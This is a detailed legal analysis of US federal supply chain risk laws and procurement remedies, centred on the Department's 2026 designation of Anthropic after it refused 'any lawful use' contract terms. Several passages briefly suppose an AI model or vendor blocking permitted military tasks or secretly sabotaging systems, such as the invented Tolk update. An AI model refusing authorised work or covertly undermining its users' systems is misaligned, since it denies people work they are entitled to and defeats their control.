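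The Department of Homeland Security, which had ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's products three years before, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds's Orion software immediately. Agencies could use Orion again once SolarWinds had fixed it and they had met the department's conditions, but Kaspersky had no way to get its products reinstated. The department saw SolarWinds as a victim that would cooperate, and it could check whether the company did.

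A case of carelessness arose under Hegseth. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances supervised them, but often lacked the skill to tell whether the engineers' commands were safe. Microsoft stopped the practice within days. Hegseth later sent the company a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit, but did not announce a designation. Judged only by the opportunity it gave a foreign intelligence service, the arrangement was a more conventional supply chain risk than anything the Department has publicly alleged about Anthropic. Microsoft is also much harder to replace, which probably helps explain the milder response.

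The harder case is a supplier that refuses to let the military use its product for certain lawful purposes, even though it is neither infiltrated nor careless. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that the California court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty this creates. In his view, a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but a vendor that the military relies on for a mission cannot also reserve control over how its product is used. A commander whose software will not carry out an order has the same problem wherever the developer is based, so the supplier's nationality does not answer this argument.

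Mongan and colleagues replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and then secretly undermined its systems. Their point is strongest when the military can see the restrictions in the contract, because it can then plan around them or buy something else. It is weaker when a contractor has built the model into a larger product, because that product's military users may never have read the developer's terms.

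### The law firms and SentinelOne

The Trump administration had used national security and contracting powers against American firms before. In March 2025 the President issued an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. It suspended the security clearances of the firm's staff and restricted their access to government buildings. It also directed agencies to require their contractors to disclose any business with Perkins Coie, and to end contracts for which the firm had been hired, as far as the law allowed. Similar orders followed against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, among others.

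The disclosure rule resembles Hegseth's order that military contractors drop Anthropic. In both cases the government pressured a firm through customers who needed government work, even when their dealings with the firm had nothing to do with that work. Hegseth went further by openly forbidding the dealings, while the President only required contractors to report them. But a contractor that has to tell the Pentagon who its lawyers are may drop a targeted law firm without being ordered to.

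A supply chain designation differs from these orders mainly in its legal basis. In the orders, the President objected to the law firms' clients, lawyers and hiring practices. He did not use a procurement statute or find that anyone might sabotage a product. A designation under Section 3252 or Section 4713 requires a written finding about a technical risk, which gives judges something specific to review but also strengthens the government's claim to deference.

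All four firms that sued won in the federal trial court in Washington in May and June 2025. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell found that the President had retaliated against the firm for its speech and associations and denied it due process. The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. In March 2026 it moved to drop the appeals, then asked a day later to continue them. That April, Anthropic's lawyers at WilmerHale, another of the four firms, cited the Jenner & Block decision in their First Amendment argument.

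Some firms made deals with the President instead of going to court. He withdrew an order against Paul Weiss after the firm promised $40 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported. Other firms made similar deals before he issued any order against them. The threat of lost government business was therefore effective even though every judge who ruled on the orders in 2025 found them unlawful.

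SentinelOne's work is closer to Anthropic's, since it sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On April 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum about Chris Krebs, a SentinelOne executive who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him for vouching for the security of the 2020 election. The memorandum revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended any clearances held by his colleagues at SentinelOne while officials reviewed them. The company said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later.

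As with Anthropic, the President used a national security measure against SentinelOne, an American technology company, after a political dispute, in this case with one of its executives. But the memorandum did not stop any agency or contractor from buying SentinelOne's products or describe them as dangerous. Leaving the software in place would have made little sense if officials had feared sabotage. A president can also revoke security clearances more easily than contracts, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely second-guess decisions to revoke one.

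### What was new in March 2026

Anthropic appears to be the first company, American or foreign, that the Department publicly designated under either statute. Mongan and colleagues knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713, and the Department used both statutes in the same week.

The reasons were also new. The government's public case against Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek depended on what a foreign state might make them do or take from them. The Department's case against Anthropic rested on the company's own conduct, including the contract terms it insisted on, its statements to the press and its questions about a military operation. The Department did not allege that Anthropic answered to a foreign government. In its risk memorandum, though, it called the company "a hostile party", a term officials had previously had little reason to use for a supplier they had cleared for top secret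 work.

The two designations also differed in reach. In the California case, the Justice Department said that the Section 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In the appeals court, the government described the Section 4713 designation more broadly, saying that contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Department contracts. A programmer at a defense contractor who used Claude to write code for a weapons system would therefore have breached only the Section 4713 designation.

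## The two supply chain risk laws, step by step

The Department could use two laws against Anthropic in the same week because Congress has granted this power twice. The older law, Section 3252, began as a provision of the defense authorization act for 2011, and the Department published an interim rule for it in November 2013 (Federal Register, 2013). In August 2018, Congress moved the power into the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. Four months later, it passed FASCSA, which gave every executive agency a similar power over a wider range of products.

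Each law lets a senior official, after making certain written findings, take a few specific steps in a government purchase, such as rejecting a bidder or telling a contractor to avoid a certain subcontractor. News reports call those written findings a "designation," but neither law uses that word for what happens to a company, and neither creates a blacklist.

### Purchases under Section 3252

Four officials can use Section 3252: the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, they can use it only when the Defense Department buys a national security system or a "covered item of supply". A covered item of supply is information technology that the Department buys to put into such a system and that could expose the system to sabotage if someone tampered with it.

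The purchase documents must also include supply chain risk, either in the criteria for choosing a supplier or in a contract clause. The Department mostly satisfies this requirement in advance through its standard terms. The DFARS's *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, part of the Department's purchasing rules, requires contracting officers to put a supply chain risk clause in every contract for information technology that is a national security system, is part of one or is "in support of" one. If an officer forgot the clause, Section 3252 probably would not apply until someone amended the contract.

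The phrase "in support of" is broader than the statute, which covers only items the Department buys "for inclusion in" a national security system. Software that tests a missile's guidance code could support the missile without becoming part of it. The statute controls when a rule conflicts with it, so a supplier of testing software would have a decent argument that Section 3252 does not cover its product.

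In such a purchase, the official can exclude a supplier that fails a qualification standard for supply chain risk, or a bidder that gets an unacceptable rating on that risk when the Department compares proposals. The official can also refuse to let a contractor subcontract with a particular source, or direct the contractor not to consider that source.

The power over subcontractors matters most for AI developers, whose models often reach the military inside another company's product. It is also the easiest to use, because the Department can exclude a subcontractor that hasn't failed any standard or rating, which it can't do to a direct bidder. It needs only the written determination that the law requires in every case.

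Congress gave the secretary of energy a similar power for nuclear weapons and related systems. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6327*, the energy secretary can also ban awards to a risky source for up to two years. Section 3252 applies to particular purchases and includes no general ban on awards. It is unclear from the text whether one determination can cover many purchases at once.

### What officials must do first

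The statute's procedure is now short. The official consults "procurement or other relevant officials" and then signs a determination, which can be classified. In it, the official must find that the country's security requires this step against supply chain risk, and that officials could not reasonably rely on less intrusive measures instead. Before acting, the official must notify the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. If the system belongs to an intelligence program, the official must also notify the two intelligence committees.

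The law doesn't define "less intrusive measures." For a software supplier, they could include testing each update before installing it or running the program on a network the supplier cannot reach. The notice to Congress must discuss the measures officials considered and explain why they were not reasonably available. Officials therefore have to consider some alternatives, but the law doesn't specify how many or how seriously.

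Until December 2024, more officials had to agree. The under secretary for intelligence and security first assessed the risk. Based on that assessment, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees the Department's purchasing, and the chief information officer had to state in a joint recommendation that there was a "significant supply chain risk" to a national security system. The acquisition under secretary then had to agree to the final determination.

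In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress replaced all of these steps with the consultation. The notice to Congress must still summarize "the risk assessment" behind the determination, so someone has to write one, but the statute no longer specifies who. Under the current text, a secretary who already has an assessment could consult one procurement official, sign the determination and notify Congress on the same day.

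But the Department of War has not changed its own rules to match. The July 2026 version still requires the intelligence assessment, the joint recommendation and the acquisition under secretary's concurrence. It also prevents the secretary of defense from delegating the decision below that under secretary, although Congress repealed the statutory limit on delegation. The notice to Congress is also longer, and must describe the agency's needs, justify bypassing competition and name any suppliers that had written to express interest.

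These steps may have survived by accident. The rule gives the first official's title as under secretary "for Intelligence", although Congress added "and Security" to the title in the statute in 2021, so the drafters probably copied older text. But the Department of War kept the steps in the June 2026 version, which it issued during an overhaul meant to remove unnecessary purchasing rules. Agencies normally have to follow their own regulations until they change them, so the longer procedure probably still binds officials who use Section 3252, even if it was kept by accident.

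### Secrecy under Section 3252

Section 3252 does not require officials to tell a company that they plan to exclude it, or to hear its side. It also sets no end date for an exclusion and no schedule for reviewing one.

Officials can also withhold their reasons if they find, in the written determination, that disclosure would endanger national security more than secrecy would. They may then tell the "appropriate parties" only as much as is needed to carry out the exclusion. They must also alert other agencies whose purchases may carry the same risk, and keep those alerts confidential.

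Secrecy makes sense when the evidence comes from an informant or an intercepted message, because warning the supplier could reveal to a foreign intelligence service what the Americans had found out. The case for secrecy is much weaker when officials rely on what the supplier has said in public or in contract negotiations, because the supplier already knows that evidence.

If officials withhold the reasons, Section 3252 also limits who can review the exclusion. The Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress that hears complaints from losing bidders, may not review it "in a bid protest", and the same sentence adds "or in any Federal court". The wording reads more naturally as a bar on bid protests wherever a company files them, which would leave other kinds of lawsuit open, but it could also mean that no federal court may hear any challenge.

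The bar doesn't apply if officials use Section 3252 openly. The section has no other provision on lawsuits, so a company can sue in an ordinary federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. Anthropic challenged the first designation this way, before a trial judge in California.

### How Section 4713 works

Section 4713 (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency, including the Department of Defense. It applies to purchases of "covered articles", which include nearly all information technology and telecommunications, as well as the handling of sensitive but unclassified government information, even on a contractor's own computers. The purchase doesn't have to involve a national security system, so an agency could use Section 4713 for payroll software.

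Section 4713, like Section 3252, requires supply chain risk to be part of the purchase, but the requirement is easier to satisfy. An agency can meet it by considering supply chain risk when deciding whether a supplier is "responsible", the general test of fitness for a government contract that contracting officers ordinarily apply before every award. In addition to the three kinds of exclusion available under Section 3252, an agency can declare a supplier not responsible because of supply chain risk.

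First, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly state in a written recommendation that the purchase carries a significant supply chain risk. They must review any risk assessment available through the government's information-sharing system for supply chain risk, but the law does not require that such an assessment exist.

The agency must then notify the company. The notice includes the information behind the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and gives the company 30 days to respond with information and argument. The law does not provide for a hearing. The notice stays confidential until the agency head decides, which protects the company's reputation if the agency drops the matter.

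The agency head can make the determination after considering the response and consulting the agency's chief information security officer. The determination must include the same findings on necessity and less intrusive measures that Section 3252 requires. It must also state whether it covers a single purchase or a class of purchases, so one determination can exclude a company from many contracts.

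The agency head must also notify Congress before acting. The notice goes to 13 committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate, reaching many more members than under Section 3252. It must include the joint recommendation, a summary of the reasons, and a summary of any risk assessment that officials reviewed.

If an agency notified Tolk, the invented translation company, on June 1, Tolk would have until July 1 to respond. The agency head could then sign the determination, notify Congress and have Brandt, the integrator, stop using Tolk as a subcontractor. Tolk would have 60 days from the day it learned of the exclusion to go to court.

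The agency head must review each determination every year and change the exclusion if appropriate, but the company has no right to take part. The power expires on December 31, 2033, and Congress did not say whether exclusions already in force would lapse then.

### The exception for urgent cases

An agency head can act before hearing from the company if "an urgent national security interest" requires it. The law doesn't define the phrase and leaves the judgment to the agency head, but it allows shortcuts only "to the extent necessary" to address the urgent interest.

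In an urgent case, the agency head can postpone the notice to the company and make the determination without waiting for a response. The notice to Congress can also come later, but no more than seven days after the agency acts. The joint recommendation is not among the steps that officials may postpone, so the text seems to require one even in an emergency. The agency head must still find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

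As soon as practicable, the agency must send the company the postponed notice, promptly consider its response and modify the determination if the response justifies it. Responding after the determination helps the company less than responding before it, because customers may already have replaced its product and officials would have to admit a public mistake to reverse the decision. But requiring 30 days' warning in every case would be dangerous if a supplier's next software update contained malicious code.

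The agency must also act within 60 days of an urgent determination, which is twice the ordinary response period. An agency that waited 50 days to exclude a company would struggle to explain why it could not have heard from the company first.

### Review in the D.C. Circuit

The government can steer a lawsuit to a particular court by choosing Section 4713. A company normally challenges an agency in a federal trial court and appeals if it loses. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear a challenge to a Section 4713 exclusion, and the company must file within 60 days of being notified. Only the Supreme Court can review the D.C. Circuit's decision. A company excluded under both laws therefore has to sue in two courts to lift both exclusions.

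The D.C. Circuit must hold the exclusion unlawful if it is arbitrary or otherwise contrary to law, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's powers or departs from the required procedure. The exclusion is also unlawful if it lacks "substantial support" in the administrative record, which consists of the information the deciding official relied on.

The company receives the unclassified parts of the record, except for anything privileged or otherwise legally protected. Only the judges see classified information, privileged law enforcement files and material from foreign intelligence surveillance, so the company may have to answer evidence it has never seen. The judges return the record to the government when the case ends.

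The law also bars bid protests and other lawsuits against the exclusion. It makes an exception for claims under the contract disputes statute, so a contractor that had to replace a component could presumably still seek to recover the extra cost from the government. That would help Brandt more than Tolk, because Tolk has no contract with the agency.

### Orders for many agencies

FASCSA contains another power, in Section 1323, that is easy to confuse with the one in Section 4713. A Section 4713 exclusion covers one agency's purchases, while a Section 1323 order can apply to all civilian agencies, the military or the intelligence agencies, depending on which of three officials issues it. The orders against Acronis and DeepSeek were Section 1323 orders, which is also what the term "FASCSA order" refers to in federal purchasing rules.

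These orders start with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body chaired by an official from the White House budget office. Under Title 41 of the U.S. Code, the council can recommend excluding a company or product from purchases, or removing a product from systems agencies already use. Section 4713, by contrast, covers only purchases. The council must summarize any risk assessment it reviewed or conducted and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

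The company gets notice of the recommendation and 30 days to respond, as it does under Section 4713. Where practicable, the council also tells the company what it could do to have the recommendation withdrawn, such as fix a security flaw, but the council has complete discretion over whether to offer this advice. Section 1323 has no exception for urgent cases.

The responsible official then reviews the recommendation and the company's response and decides whether to issue an order. The secretary of defense's orders can also cover other agencies' national security systems, except those for the most closely guarded intelligence, which fall to the Director of National Intelligence. If the three officials together exclude a company from the whole government, the General Services Administration and other agencies that run shared purchasing catalogs must remove the company from those catalogs.

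Agencies have to comply with an order, but they can ask the issuing official for a waiver. The request must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and describe any other steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. The issuing officials review every order at least once a year and can rescind it. A company can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit under the same rules as a Section 4713 exclusion.

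A Section 1323 order therefore has much wider effects than a Section 4713 exclusion, but it takes longer and involves more people. An agency head who wants to act alone and quickly would choose Section 4713.

### What contractors must check and report

The government enforces these orders through a standard contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), the model text agencies have been using while the government overhauls its purchasing rules. In June 2026, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposed making the overhaul permanent through formal rulemaking.

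The clause bars a contractor from supplying anything that an applicable order prohibits, or using it to perform the contract. Orders from the Secretary of Defense normally apply to Department of Defense contracts, and orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security apply to all others. Contracts that many agencies share can include all three kinds of order. To find the orders, the contractor must search the government's contractor database for "FASCSA order" and read the solicitation, which can list orders that the database leaves out.

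A new order applies to an existing contract only once the agency adds it to the contract, which the agency should do within six months of deciding that the contract needs it. But if a contractor's quarterly search of the database shows that it has supplied or used a newly prohibited product, it must tell the agency within 72 hours. A contractor may therefore have to report a product months before it has to stop supplying or using it.

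The report covers much the same details as a bidder's disclosure before an award. If required information is missing from the first report and the contractor learns it later, the contractor has another 72 hours to send it.

Contractors must pass nearly all of these duties on to their subcontractors, including those that sell ordinary commercial products. They don't have to pass on the quarterly search, so a small software company several tiers down may learn of an order only when a customer tells it.

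The clause's definition of a FASCSA order leaves out exclusions under Sections 4713 and 3252. A contractor could search the database and find neither, so the agency has to notify its contractors in some other way. The model text also includes detailed procedures for government-wide orders but none for a Section 4713 exclusion.

### The two definitions

All these powers require a finding of supply chain risk, but the two laws define it differently. The table shows the main parts of each definition. FASCSA orders use the Section 4713 definition.

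| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | "a covered system" | "covered articles" |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

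Both definitions cover the product's life from design to maintenance. Section 4713 adds "disposition, or retirement", so it would cover recovering data from discarded computers. It protects the information that a product stores or transmits as well as the product's operation.

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The word could mean a hostile foreign power, a terrorist group or anyone who sets out to harm the United States. A supplier that merely bargains hard is difficult to fit under the term. However, the adversary need not be the supplier, as the SolarWinds attack showed, so the Department could exclude a careless company without calling it an adversary.

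"Any person" is much broader. In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies, so the words can cover an American supplier, a disgruntled employee or an outside hacker. FASCSA also bars agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it has foreign owners, so Congress evidently wanted officials to consider more than nationality.

The verbs matter more for AI. To "subvert" a system is to undermine it, which suggests hostility or at least concealment. "Manipulate" can be just as hostile, but it can also simply mean to control or alter. Under the narrower reading, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and covers only hostile acts like those. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list this way.

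The broader reading is based on how Congress changed the Section 3252 wording when it wrote FASCSA. Congress kept most of the list but replaced "subvert" and "degrade" with "manipulate", which suggests that it wanted to cover more. It also added "extract data", which someone could do without damaging anything. These changes are some evidence for the broader reading, although legislators sometimes vary their wording without much thought.

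Suppose Tolk told the command that its next update would stop the model from translating map coordinates. The update would change how the command's system worked, so officials could plausibly say that Tolk was manipulating it. They would have a harder case under Section 3252, because Tolk announced the change and wasn't trying to help an enemy.

If Tolk only refused to drop the targeting rule from its contract, it would not have altered the model, so officials would have to argue that the refusal showed a risk of later tampering. Neither definition rules out that argument, since both cover what someone "may" do and neither sets a minimum likelihood. The risk has to be "significant" only for the joint recommendation, which Section 4713 and the Department's own rules both require.

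The purchasing rules also encourage officials to look beyond sabotage when they gather evidence. The Department of Energy's text lists 13 kinds of supply chain risk information, including foreign control or influence, whether a supplier can deliver its products "as expected", and what alternatives the market offers. These facts can help officials judge how much harm a supplier could do, but an unreliable supplier is not necessarily one that might sabotage or manipulate its product.

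### The three powers compared

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Section 1323 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Head of any executive agency | Secretary of Homeland Security, secretary of defense or Director of National Intelligence, on the council's recommendation |
| Reach | Purchases for national security systems | One agency's purchases of nearly any information technology | Purchases and existing systems across a group of agencies |
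| Notice to the company | None required | 30 days to respond, or a later response in urgent cases | 30 days to respond |
| Court review | No special procedure, but no bid protests if officials withhold their reasons | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Duration | No end date or scheduled review | Yearly review; the power expires at the end of 2033 | Yearly review; the power expires at the end of 2033 |

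Section 3252 protects a company less than Section 4713 does, but it applies to fewer purchases. An official who wants to exclude a company from purchases of ordinary office software has to use Section 4713 or persuade the council, and in either case has to let the company respond.

### What neither law authorizes

Neither law lets the government forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with an excluded company. Both authorize only actions taken "in the course of conducting a covered procurement". Officials can direct a contractor to avoid a source only for subcontracts "under the contract". A defense contractor can therefore still buy from the excluded company for its own civilian products, invest in the company, or sell to it. Government-wide orders don't cover this business either, because the standard clause applies them only to what a contractor supplies or uses in performing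 the contract.

Congress has written broader bans when it wanted them. The Department of Energy's text puts certain prohibitions, but not FASCSA orders, in a separate group that applies "regardless of connection to contract". That group includes the Section 889 ban on using Huawei equipment, a ban on certain business in Sudan, and a ban on knowingly doing business worth more than $10,000 with Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

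A newer law bars the Department of Defense from contracting with a company that retains a lobbyist who also represents a listed Chinese military company, even if the lobbyist has nothing to do with the contract. Alibaba challenged the ban, and on July 5, 2026, a federal court in California ordered the Department to waive it temporarily for Alibaba's lobbyists and their other clients. Whatever the outcome of the case, the Department can cite a statute that regulates its contractors' other relationships, while sections 3252 and 4713 contain no similar provision.

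The laws are less clear about tools that a contractor uses for all its work. Many companies buy one AI subscription for all employees, and an engineer may use it on both civilian and military projects. A government-wide order would forbid its use on the military project, because the clause covers anything the contractor uses in performing the contract. Sections 3252 and 4713, however, refer only to subcontracts, and a general subscription that the company would have bought anyway may not be a subcontract under any particular government contract.

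## Other ways to drop or exclude a vendor

The Department of Defense could have stopped using Claude without a supply chain law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case*, wrote that the government can stop buying from Anthropic whenever it wants, as long as it uses the procurement system Congress built. Some of that system's tools end an agency's own purchases, while others can shut a company out of federal work for years. Most of them have little effect on a model inside another contractor's product.

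### Buying from someone else

Many federal contracts run for a year and include several option years. Only the government can use an option, so an agency that is unhappy with a vendor can let the contract run out. The agency doesn't have to make a finding about the vendor or pay for the years it doesn't buy.

In the next competition, the agency has to judge bids by the criteria it published. If it needs a model without certain usage restrictions, it can make that a requirement and reject bidders that refuse. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A company that wins a protest usually gets a new evaluation rather than the contract.

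Congress also lets an agency exclude a particular company from a contract competition in order to build up an alternative supplier. The agency head must find, for example, that the exclusion would increase competition and probably lower costs, or that the country would need a second source in an emergency. An agency that had come to depend on one AI developer could use this power without calling the developer a security risk.

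None of this affects subcontracts, because the winning bidder chooses its own suppliers unless the contract restricts them.

An agency's motive can still make an otherwise lawful step unlawful. In 1996 the Supreme Court heard the case of Keen Umbehr, a Kansas trash hauler who said his county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. But refusing a contract term is different from criticizing officials. Even the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which supported Anthropic in the appeals court, accepted that the government may decline to contract with companies that cannot meet its terms.

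### Ending a contract early

Under the standard purchasing rules, the government can end almost any contract early for its own convenience. A private customer who did this would usually be in breach. The practice goes back to the end of the Civil War, when the military no longer needed much of what it had ordered.

The contracting officer only has to decide that ending the contract is in the government's interest, and the written notice can take effect the same day. For a commercial product, the government pays the share of the price that matches the work done, plus reasonable costs caused by the termination. It does not pay the profit the vendor expected on the unfinished work.

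A vendor that objects files a claim with the contracting officer, then goes to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It can defeat the termination itself only by showing that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion. Judges presume that officials act in good faith and require strong evidence otherwise, so vendors rarely succeed. Those that do normally get money, but the contract stays terminated.

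Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department was a prototype "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that is mostly exempt from the standard rules. How the Department could end it therefore depended on its terms.

An agency that needs time to decide can instead issue a stop-work order, typically for up to 90 days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent such orders to Anthropic after the President's announcement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency also told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used Anthropic's models. Such an instruction can also affect other companies' projects, at least while the pause lasts.

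The government can't terminate a subcontract directly. It can end the prime contract, which also ends the subcontractor's part of the work, but then it loses the whole product. It can also ask the prime contractor to replace a component. Under many contracts the government can order such a change and pay for it, but contracts for commercial products normally require both sides to agree.

### Writing the term into the contract

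In a memorandum dated January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. The rule does not name any company, but a developer that refuses the clause cannot sell AI services to the Department.

The clause lets the government, rather than the developer, decide which uses are allowed. Only the law then limits the Department's use, and its own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret that law. But the model could still refuse a task that the contract permits, so the Department would also need a promise about how the model behaves.

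Civilian agencies have moved in the same direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration drafted a clause that would give the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose.

Industry Trade Associations (2026), a brief from four technology groups that supported Anthropic, pointed out that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where practicable. Contracts for those products are supposed to use commercial terms, plus clauses that a law or executive order requires or that match standard commercial practice. A developer could argue that an "any lawful use" clause fits none of these categories, since AI companies routinely restrict what customers do with their models. That is a reasonable argument against putting the clause in every contract, but it is weaker when a particular command can explain why it needs unrestricted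 use, because the preference for commercial products applies only to products that meet the agency's needs.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) criticized how the Department pursued its terms, saying that its threats and punitive measures undercut a coherent published strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems.

The memorandum couldn't change existing contracts on its own, since a vendor normally has to agree to new license terms. It also has limited effect on subcontractors. The language the Department proposed to Anthropic would have let the Department's contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes too. But a prime contractor can pass on only the rights it has. If the developer won't grant the necessary rights, the prime contractor has to find another model or lose the work.

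### Catalogs, cloud approvals and clearances

The General Services Administration runs catalogs of products at prices it has negotiated. Either side can normally cancel a catalog contract with 30 days' notice, even if no one is at fault. On February 27, the day of the President's announcement, the agency also suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI systems. Losing a catalog listing makes a product harder to buy, but an agency can still buy it through a separate contract or from a reseller.

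Cloud services also need security approval. In June 2025, Claude received approval for the most sensitive unclassified work, both from the Department and under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program. Officials can withdraw an approval if a service no longer meets the security requirements, and each agency also decides what may run on its own systems. Withdrawing an approval can affect other contractors, because a cloud product that sends federal data to an outside model generally needs that model's service to be approved too. But officials would need a security reason, and refusing a contract term does not make a vendor's service less secure.

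A facility clearance lets a company handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can suspend or revoke it, usually because of security failures, foreign influence or executives who lack personal clearances. The agency can also end a clearance a company no longer needs for any contract. A company can try to fix the problem or ask the agency to reconsider, but it is unlikely to win in court.

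A subcontractor needs its own clearance to handle classified information, so revoking a company's clearance removes its staff from classified projects at every level of the contracting chain. The government may still be able to use the company's model. Anthropic had no part in running Claude after delivery, so if it had lost its clearance, the Department could have kept Claude on its classified networks, though possibly with less help from Anthropic's engineers.

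### Suspension and debarment

Agencies ordinarily shut a company out of federal contracting under subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. They can suspend the company temporarily, while officials investigate or a court case is pending, or debar it for a fixed term. Either exclusion normally applies across the executive branch, and the government publishes the company's name in its contractor database.

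An agency can debar a company after a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, bid rigging or similar offenses. It can also debar a company without a conviction or judgment if a preponderance of the evidence (meaning more likely than not) shows a serious violation, such as deliberately failing to perform a contract. Any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects whether the company is a responsible contractor now is also grounds for debarment. To suspend a company, an agency needs only "adequate evidence" of misconduct, such as an indictment, but it must also find that it needs to act immediately.

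A company facing suspension or debarment receives written notice of the reasons and has 30 days to respond. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and the case doesn't rest on a conviction or indictment, it can usually call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The official deciding the case must also consider whether the company has already fixed the problem. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years, and a suspension must normally end within 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun. A company that loses can sue in a federal trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act.

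A company can't win new federal contracts once an agency proposes to debar it. Existing contracts and subcontracts can continue unless the agency head orders otherwise. The $45,000 limit on most new subcontracts also starts with the proposal, unless a contractor has a compelling reason to exceed it.

Refusing a new contract term is not among the listed grounds for debarment, and the catch-all ground would be hard to apply because a company that turns down a deal hasn't broken a promise. The case for debarment would be stronger if a developer had agreed to any lawful use and then blocked one. The rules also forbid debarring a company as punishment, as Industry Trade Associations noted. Hegseth's public statement that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal" would have made it harder for the government to argue that a debarment wasn't punishment.

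### Debarment without the procedure

Officials sometimes stop dealing with a company without opening a debarment case. Courts call this de facto debarment and treat it as unlawful. The doctrine draws heavily on *Gonzalez v. Freeman*, a 1964 case about a company that the Agriculture Department had barred from a commodity program for five years. The federal appeals court in Washington held that, although nobody has a right to a government contract, an agency can't take away a company's eligibility to compete without fair procedures.

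The same court extended this protection in 1980 to Old Dominion Dairy, whose case later helped Hesai. Officials had not formally debarred the dairy, but the court ruled that they should have told it about the accusations against it in time for it to respond.

A company normally has to show more than a lost contract. It needs evidence, from officials' statements or a pattern of rejections, that the agency has decided not to deal with it in future. Officials who want to drop a vendor quietly seldom provide such evidence. President Trump did so in his first post about Anthropic, writing that the government "will not do business with them again".

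In the appeals court, Industry Trade Associations argued that the Section 4713 designation was a de facto debarment because it left Anthropic almost no way into the defense market. The government replied that it had only kept one company's software out of one department's contracts. The California court found in its own case that the measures as a whole had taken away Anthropic's right to be considered for government work, a view closer to the associations'. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Department had promptly explained the exclusion and let the company contest it afterward.

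A company that wins on this ground usually gets a chance to respond or to compete again, but the agency can still reject it. The doctrine therefore matters most to a vendor that can disprove the accusation. It helps much less when everyone agrees that the vendor refused a term and the dispute is over whether that refusal should count against it.

### What a president can order

Presidents can set purchasing policy for the whole executive branch. They mostly rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them issue directives they consider necessary for economical and efficient purchasing. They also have constitutional authority to supervise agencies and command the military. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because a model doesn't comply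 with that order, the vendor must pay to remove the model.

Courts disagree about how much power the 1949 act gives the president. In 1979 the appeals court in Washington let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, because lower prices would save the government money. In 1996 the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labor law. Appeals courts have since split over President Biden's minimum wage for contractors. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court, ruled in 2024 that the act didn't authorize the minimum wage.

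A presidential order banning one named company is harder to defend than a general policy, because it bypasses Congress's competition requirement and its rules on when agencies may exclude a source. Soon after the government-wide ban on Anthropic was announced, Lawfare argued that the ban had no apparent statutory basis and that vendors could challenge any contract terminations that relied on it.

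Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers was nevertheless the only one it lost outright. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had cited the procurement statutes only in passing, and the California court found this too little to show that the President clearly lacked authority. So the California ruling doesn't settle whether a president may blacklist a company by decree.

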